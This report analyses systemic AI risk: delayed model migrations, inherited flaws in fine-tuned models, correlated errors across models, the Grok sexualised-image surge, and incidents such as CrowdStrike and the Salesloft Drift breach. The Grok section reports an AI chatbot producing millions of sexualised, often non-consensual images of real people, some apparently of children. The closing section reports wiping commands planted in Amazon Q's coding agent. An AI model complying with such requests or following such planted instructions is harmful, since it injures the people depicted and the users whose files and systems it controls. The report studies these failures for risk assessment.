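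Among the genuine late migrations, 40 per cent repaired a failure in a working product, 45 per cent were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 per cent tidied up lists of models. The 82 per cent figure is therefore not the share of projects that broke. Some developers may have stopped using the model before the deadline and changed the code later. The study also leaves out projects that never migrated, so it cannot show what share of all products were late.

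Most of the failures were obvious because the software reported an error. But in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the software hid the failure. Programmers often write code that catches an error and displays something friendlier. When the model became unavailable, some of this code returned an apology in the chat window, an empty result or demonstration content. One app identified every animal as a golden retriever, and its users had no obvious way to know that no model had analyzed their photos. Another project's AI analysis failed in this way for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

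Kim argues that longer notice would help developers migrate on time. After adjustment, 89 per cent of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66 per cent from OpenAI's models, for which OpenAI usually gave longer notice. The lowest rate, about 13 per cent, was for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice. However, the Assistants API was a set of features rather than a model, and replacing it required rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have led developers to plan ahead.

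Without that case, the benefit of longer notice is less clear. In Kim's unadjusted figures, between 79 and 97 per cent of migrations were late for the four models with 60 to 62 days' notice, compared with 59 to 97 per cent for the four retirements with about six months' notice. Six months may help somewhat, but these results do not show that it solves the problem.

Longer notice also prolongs exposure if the old model is flawed. In the example with 400 pinned products, if every maker waited until the shutdown, 60 days' notice would allow 24,000 product-days of exposure and 180 days' notice would allow 72,000. The usual notice periods make sense for a model that is merely old, but if the model has a serious flaw, the provider may have to use its safety exception to give less notice and accept that more products will break.

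Even developers who switch on time may not check the new model. Only 4.5 per cent of the matched commits mentioned a set of tests for comparing the models. Most developers stayed with the same provider and usually moved to the successor it recommended, so a flaw in that successor could reach many products at about the same time.

### Why a fix to the base model does not reach fine-tuned versions

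Some companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past replies to customers. The new version starts from the base model's weights, so it can inherit the base model's flaws, as Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021. The company's examples might correct a flaw, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to use the right tone with customers has little reason to include examples that would stop it from inventing tax deductions.

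If the provider later repairs the base model, it creates new weights, but the fine-tuned version still contains the old weights with the company's adjustments. Those adjustments were made for the old weights and may not work with the new ones, so the company normally has to fine-tune the repaired model and test it again. The provider can still filter the fine-tuned version's answers, but this does not remove the flaw from the model.

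Moving a fine-tuned product to a new model takes much more work than changing the model's name in the code. In Kim's data, the median migration added 693 lines of code for fine-tuned applications and six for those that used only prompts. The first figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 62 commits, but it suggests that owners of fine-tuned applications have a stronger reason to delay switching models.

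Some will also be unable to repeat the training with the same provider. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. A customer who discovers an inherited flaw after that date will therefore have to rely on prompts and filters, switch to a standard model, or fine-tune a model elsewhere.

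How long an inherited flaw can last depends on the platform. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models, so those built on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027. On Microsoft's schedule, fine-tuned versions of the same model can run until 1 October 2027, 18 months after Microsoft moved standard deployments of the base model to GPT-5.1.

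## When many products fail together because they share a model

If a tax app, a tutoring site and a bank's help desk all call the same model through an API, a flaw in that model can affect all three on the same day. Researchers call it a monoculture when many products depend on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop. Sharing a model makes products fail at the same time, though it doesn't make the average product more likely to fail. Using models from different companies gives only partial protection, because language models often make the same mistakes.

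### Independent and shared flaws

Suppose k products each have probability p of a serious flaw in a given month. The expected number of flawed products is kp, whether or not they share a model. The chance that all of them are flawed is p^k if the flaws are independent, but p if the flaws come only from a model they all share.

Sharing a model also raises the variance, which measures how widely the number of flawed products spreads around its average. For k independent products that each have a probability p of a flaw, the variance is kp(1 − p). If the products share a model, either none or all k are flawed, so the variance is k²p(1 − p). The table gives the results for 100 products that each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw.

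| | Independent flaws | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed products | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one flawed product | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are flawed | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |

If 100 products have independent flaws, at least one is flawed in most months, but rarely more than three are. If they share a model, all 100 are flawed together in one month out of 100, and none are flawed in the rest.

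If every flawed product did the same amount of damage, the expected damage would be the same whether the products failed together or separately. But simultaneous failures do more harm when people use one product as a backup for another. Someone who doubts a health app's answer may ask a second app, and a company may have one model check code that another wrote. Neither check helps much if both models have the same flaw.

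In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) analyses a case between the two extremes, in which all the models get some questions wrong and err independently on the rest. Suppose all the models fail on the same 1 per cent of questions, and each gets 10 per cent of the others wrong. One model is then wrong on 10.9 per cent of questions, two are both wrong on about 2 per cent, and three are all wrong on about 1.1 per cent. Adding more models cannot bring the share of questions they all get wrong below 1 per cent.

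### Hiring with a shared algorithm

The calculation assumes that one product's result doesn't affect another's, which isn't true in hiring because two firms cannot hire the same person. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that in such cases a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

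In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The staff rankings are less accurate but independent of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. If both use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own staff instead, it gets an independent judgment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that would make the two hires worse on average if both firms used it than if neither did. Each firm would still do better by using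 that algorithm, whatever the other did.

The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first in each must still be better on average than the candidate ranked second in it. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Even then, the result doesn't apply to every algorithm, because one that was accurate enough would rank the two best candidates first, and the firms would hire both.

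Later work suggests that the harm in hiring may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also reject the common argument that a shared algorithm would shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms the firms use. This reply doesn't apply to chatbots, because giving one user a bad answer doesn't free up a good answer for someone else.

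### Shared data and shared models

In their 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues warned that if nearly all products in a field were built on a few models, the quirks of those models could cause failures across the field. The same person might then get a bad result from every system they used. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues called this "outcome homogenisation" and tested whether sharing models causes it.

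The score is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 20 per cent of people independently, we would expect all three to fail the same 0.8 per cent of people. If all three actually fail the same 4 per cent, the score is 5.

The researchers trained sets of small models on German credit records and US census data, in which each model predicted something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population. Both kinds of model had nearly identical error rates, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

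Experiments on whether models built on the same foundation model share more failures gave mixed results. In one, image models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on the foundation model CLIP, and others learned only from the celebrity photographs. The CLIP models had fewer failures in common than the others, though Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had expected more. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept those models from learning the quirks of the photographs.

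How a foundation model was adapted also mattered. Adding a simple classifier to the language model RoBERTa and leaving the original weights unchanged produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning. But a method that changed less than 0.1 per cent of the weights gave about the same result as full fine-tuning, so the number of weights two products share is a poor guide to how often they will fail together. The experiments used small classifiers and did not test chatbots that differ only in their prompts.

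Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain how shared data can make separate models fail on the same cases. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn to judge correctly only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case five models trained on that sample would all lack an example. If each model had its own random sample, the chance that all five lacked an example would be about 0.7 per cent. Retraining on the same sample with different random settings cannot supply the missing examples.

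### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

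When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Companies that each choose one of the best available models may therefore get less diversity than one would expect from the number of suppliers.

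Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

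Later studies also found that models from different companies share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Six leading judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07, so a weaker model may sometimes be a more useful second opinion than another leading one.

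In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Taking a vote among models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but correct models were often outvoted.

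Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The study scored how far answers deviated from a standard, not whether they were correct, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often every model fails at once. Chen found that all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. An error in the answer key could also make every model look wrong on a problem that some had solved.

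Chen found that at least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly when the models could choose from a list of answers, but all of them failed on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. With a list, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. People who use chatbots rarely supply a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the available products would fail together.

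### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, both would be wrong on 4 per cent. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each fails independently on 40 per cent of the rest, both are wrong on 8 per cent. Someone who ignored difficulty would see twice as many joint failures as expected and might wrongly conclude that the models shared a flaw.

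In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object to earlier measurements, including those of Kim and colleagues, because any claim that models agree too much depends on a null model, a description of how much they would agree if they were independent. They reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a null model from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The excess correlation on HELM shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

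The result also depended on the choice of models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but they found more as they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample shares a weakness, researchers using this analysis cannot distinguish questions that expose it from questions that are simply hard. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement.

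*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for question difficulty by comparing the wrong answers each pair of models shares with the wrong answers other models give to the same question. This accounts for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but it would still miss a weakness common to all the models.

Some of the evidence for monoculture holds up despite the objection. On Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that matched developer and model family better than accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, and they concluded that some monoculture exists there. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the data could not reveal the similarity.

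The cause of a shared failure may not matter to someone who needs a correct answer, because if every model gets the question wrong, they have no better product to try. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Training models on more varied data could remove a shared blind spot, but it may not help with a question that is hard for any model. The objection that models fail together because some questions are hard also doesn't apply to products that call the same model, since they all share any flaw in its weights.

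### Repairing a shared model

Sharing a model makes a flaw easier to fix once someone finds it. If 100 products call one model, its provider can repair it once for every product that accepts the update, whereas 100 developers whose separate models have the same flaw would each have to find and repair it. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination in hiring might be easier to detect and eliminate if every decision came from one algorithm.

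Repairing a shared model can fix many products at once, but a faulty repair can spread just as widely. Products built on similar models from different companies may benefit least from shared repairs, because the models can have the same mistake but each company has to repair its own.

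## When users copy a harmful use from one another

Harmful interactions can also multiply while the model stays the same, because users copy harmful prompts from one another. Researchers measured this growth unusually well for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use on his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, many users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes.

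### How the requests spread

Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to a photograph with a one-line request, and the account would post the altered picture in the same conversation. The Quint, an Indian news site, traced such requests back to 17 December 2025 and found more from 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. X had made image editing much easier on 29 December.

The trend began with pictures of famous people and then spread to private individuals, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026). Some users uploaded photos that had not been on X. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The surge began that day, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok had posted 311,762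 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

The easier editing feature was already available on the last two days of the earlier period, so its launch alone probably doesn't explain the surge. Publicity and imitation are more likely causes, though the totals don't show how many people copied Musk and how many copied other users. One count of users' requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, two days after his post. Grok was posting an average of about 490,000 images a day at the time, so that count probably covered only some kinds of request.

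### How many of the images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included any photorealistic picture of someone in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

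The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's results. CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Applying these shares to all 4.6 million images gave about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

Because the sample is so large, sampling error in the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images add further uncertainty to both estimates.

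Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's higher total is consistent with this estimate, because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost 2 million of CCDH's images showed women, which is close to Conger and colleagues' figure.

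CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. AFP noted that CCDH's report did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people shown. Musk's bikini picture, which he requested himself, would probably meet CCDH's definition. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The number of non-consensual images is unknown, but even if only one in ten of the 3 million altered a real person's photograph without consent, there would be 300,000.

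A smaller study, *Grok’d*, did examine prompts. CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, analysed 1,625 requests from 7 January and found that 72 per cent concerned women and that 98 per cent of those were sexualised. But CIR had collected requests for abusive images, so these percentages don't apply to everything people asked Grok to make.

Hand counts gave much lower numbers. Reuters found 102 attempts in ten minutes around midday on 2 January, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. That rate would come to about 15,000 attempts a day, compared with 199,612 requests in the other count for the same date. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

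### Why a constant rate gives the wrong answer

The simple formula for expected harmful interactions uses a constant number of interactions and a constant failure rate. When users choose whether to ask for something harmful, it helps to split the failure rate in two:

**harmful interactions per day = requests per day × share that seek the harmful use × chance that the model complies**

Imitation can raise both the number of requests and the share that are harmful, even if the model's compliance rate stays the same. Suppose a chatbot receives a million image requests a day, one in 1,000 of them seeks a harmful image, and the model complies with 80 per cent of those, producing 800 harmful images a day. If a trend then triples the number of requests and raises the harmful share to 30 per cent, the same model produces 720,000 a day. A tester who measured the compliance rate correctly but assumed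 that usage would not change would underestimate the number of harmful images by a factor of 900.

The table below converts the published totals for Grok into daily averages. The last row uses a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026).

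| Dates | Type of image | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All | 35,000 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December–8 January | All | 490,000 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December–8 January | Sexualised, women only | 200,000 | Conger and colleagues |
| 29 December–8 January | Sexualised, anyone | 273,000 | CCDH, in The Decoder |
| 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | 161,000 | Oh, in Bloomberg |

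Anyone who used the nine days up to 30 December to predict the next nine would have expected about 312,000 images, but there were 4.4 million. The number of sexualised images must also have grown, because the 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the second period were almost six times the total number of images in the first.

An average daily rate can give the wrong count for particular days even when the total is right. CCDH's 11-day average implies that Grok posted about 546,000 sexualised images on 29 and 30 December together. Grok cannot have posted that many, because it posted only 311,762 images of any kind in the nine days that ended on 30 December. Nearly all the harm came later, so a restriction on 30 December would have prevented far more of it than the average suggests.

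It is harder to show how much the harmful share rose. Images that CCDH did not class as sexualised averaged about 147,000 a day, around four times the earlier total for all images, which means that many people also came for other kinds of picture. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of about 20,000 images. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* dates the posts in that study to between 25 December and 1 January. CCDH's later figure of 65 per cent is consistent with a rising share, but the two groups used different definitions.

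Imitation, like infection, can be described by the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose 500 people see each harmful image and one in 250 of them makes a similar one the next day. Each image then leads to two more, and the number of new images doubles daily. If the provider closes the feature to nine in ten users, each image leads to only 0.2 more on average, so 1,000 images would be followed by 200 the next day and 40 the day after.

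Doubling cannot continue for long, because people lose interest and new imitators run out. If requests had kept doubling daily from the 199,612 counted on 2 January, there would have been nearly 13 million on 8 January alone, almost three times the number of images Grok posted in all 11 days. An early forecast can therefore be far too low if it assumes a constant rate, or far too high if it assumes continued growth.

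### What public posting added

Someone who finds a harmful use in a private chat has to tell others before they can copy it. On X, Grok's account posted the result next to the request, so anyone who read the conversation could learn the wording and see that it worked. Public posting also increased the harm to the people whose photographs Grok altered, since the image could appear beneath their own post, where friends and strangers could see it.

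Some users defended the trend by pointing out that "nudify" apps already existed. Without Grok, some of its users might have gone to those apps. But the other leading websites for such content averaged only 79 images an hour combined, according to TechSpot, compared with Oh's count of 6,700 an hour for Grok, so it is unlikely that most of Grok's images replaced ones people would have made on those sites. The comparison does not show how many people would have used private apps, whose output is much harder to count.

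Because the posts were public, researchers could also count them. Grok's separate app and website let people generate sexual images in private, and none of the estimates above includes those images.

### What each restriction changed

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew or planned. Reports date the first restriction to 8 or 9 January, about five days later. At the surge's average rate, each day of delay allowed about 200,000 more sexualised images of women.

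That first restriction limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The features had previously been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and people could still use the separate app without a subscription. Conger and colleagues report that the change greatly reduced the number of images. It did so by leaving fewer people able to make requests, and so to imitate what they saw, but it did not make Grok less likely to comply with a subscriber's request. If the count of requests is right, interest had peaked several days earlier, so the restriction may not account for all the fall.

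On 14 January X blocked Grok from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, for both free and paying users, MLex reported. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this block applied worldwide, but that X blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

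Accounts differ on whether xAI restricted the separate app. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says that xAI also blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the app at around that time. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users create sexual content. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Any restrictions xAI added in January did not work reliably.

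Stopping new images did not remove the old ones. Engadget reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct web address.

### How governments responded

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that public posting also matters under the UK's Online Safety Act, which treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post but may not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot. Ofcom said in October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide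 whether X had complied, but it had not yet issued even a provisional decision.

Police searched X's Paris office in February in a wider investigation that covered Grok's sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of the case and asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

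Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, and related companies. The states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Virginia also alleges that the paid-only limit let the companies profit from the abuse. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. No court had ruled on the claims when Libnanews' *Grok* reported on them.

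The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case was still open in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it was part of the platform or closely connected to it. She also questions whether the EU needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones.

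Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has nevertheless banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A German think tank found that nine of the EU's ten most popular "undressing" websites were still accessible when the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

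## Consumer reach and depth of integration compared

Grok's images multiplied because so many people could ask for them. A model with few users can also do widespread harm if it controls systems that many other people depend on, such as a payroll or a hospital's records. The number of users generally matters more for harm from what a chatbot tells people, such as bad health advice, while the model's connections to other systems generally matter more for faults in code, payments and infrastructure.

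### What makes an integration deep

Integration depth is how far other systems act on a model's output without a person checking it. It depends on what the model has permission to do, how many of its actions take effect without review, and how many people or records each connected system covers.

If an airline uses a model to draft replies that a clerk reads before sending, the clerk may catch a bad draft. If the airline lets the model change bookings itself, a mistake can leave a passenger without a seat. If the model can also change the flight schedule, one mistake can affect everyone on the plane. Even an agent that can only look up customer records can still leak them.

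Reviewing an agent's work takes a lot of labour. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, reviewing them all takes 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. A firm that bought the agent to save labour may check only a sample.

### An invented comparison

The earlier formula for harmful interactions needs two more terms to cover both a chatbot and an agent:

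**people affected = uses × failure rate × share of faulty outputs that take effect × people per faulty output**

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users who each make one request a week, and one answer in a million is bad. The chatbot then gives 500 bad answers a week. If one in ten people who receive a bad answer acts on it, the chatbot harms 50 people a week.

Now suppose 2,000 firms each use an agent that takes 10,000 unchecked actions a week. At the same failure rate, 20 of those 20 million actions are faulty. If each faulty action affects the records of 5,000 people, the agent affects 100,000 people, or 2,000 times as many as the chatbot. The agent affects more people than the chatbot as long as each faulty action affects more than 2.5 people on average.

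Other plausible assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 100,000 |
| Each faulty agent action touches one person's record | 50 | 20 |
| Only one in 10,000 people whose records the agent touches comes to harm | 50 | 10 |
| Chatbot users make 26 requests a week, and firms catch 99% of the agent's faults | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot users make 26 requests a week, and one answer in 10,000 is bad | 130,000 | 100,000 |

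ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week each in July 2025, so one request per user is a low estimate. The third row matters because the original example counts only people who act on the chatbot's bad advice, but anyone whose record the agent touches, even though an error such as a wrong postcode may never hurt anybody.

The agent's faults may also occur at the same time. At a fault rate of one in a million actions, the 2,000 firms would have about 1,000 faulty actions in a year. If the flaw appeared only in a task that every firm ran on the last night of December, about half the firms could have a faulty action that night, affecting 5 million records before anyone could react.

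### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest large example of deep integration comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, makes a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The update was a data file describing attack techniques to look for. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let bad data through, and the data made Windows crash. Falcon includes AI models, but they did not cause the crash.

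CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out data files all at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. A customer on an older version could therefore still receive the faulty file, much as a company that pins a model still gets any change the provider makes to its filters. CrowdStrike later promised to stagger these updates too and give customers more control over them.

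Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. ChatGPT had nearly 60 times that many weekly users the following spring. Microsoft attributed the outage's wide impact to the fact that many CrowdStrike customers ran critical services.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after little more than an hour. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had to gain direct access to each crashed computer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online by 24 July and about 99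 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Tully and colleagues repeatedly checked from outside whether internet services were responding at 2,232 US hospitals that used the same brand of patient-record software. They detected disruptions at 759 of the hospitals, or 34 per cent. The connections that hospitals use to exchange patient records had averaged six outages a day in the previous two weeks, but had 128 on 19 July. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The researchers could not tell whether any patient was harmed, and staff may have had other ways to reach some of the systems.

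Delta Air Lines staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers. That is at least 25 customers per server, although a few servers probably caused much of the disruption, since the failure crippled Delta's crew-tracking system. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights. Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue that quarter, according to Fortune (2024), and Gizmodo cites an estimate that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion.

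### The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025

Drift was an AI chatbot, owned by the software company Salesloft, that businesses used to talk to visitors on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password, so anyone who stole the token could get into the records without going through the chatbot.

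Between March and June 2025, the thieves had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored its code, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens to export data from at least 8 to 18 August and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

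One of the victims, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in on 12 August and over the next few days worked out how many support cases Cloudflare had and how fast Salesforce allowed downloads. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach six days later and notified the affected customers on 2 September.

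The stolen text included messages that Cloudflare's customers had written to its support staff, so the breach could affect a customer who had never used the chatbot. Some customers had pasted passwords or technical logs into their messages. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the data. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, two days after the last theft Larsen and colleagues had confirmed at that point. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft had also indicated that customers who had not connected the two were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts,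 and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

### Compromised AI coding tools

AI coding tools can spread harm quickly because developers often give them access to files, servers and cloud accounts. In July 2025 an intruder added malicious instructions to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that works inside the code editor VS Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

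AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with more access than it needed, which let an intruder change the assistant's public code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. The malicious code had a syntax error and never ran. Amazon withdrew the version, but the code stayed on computers that had already installed it until their owners updated the extension.

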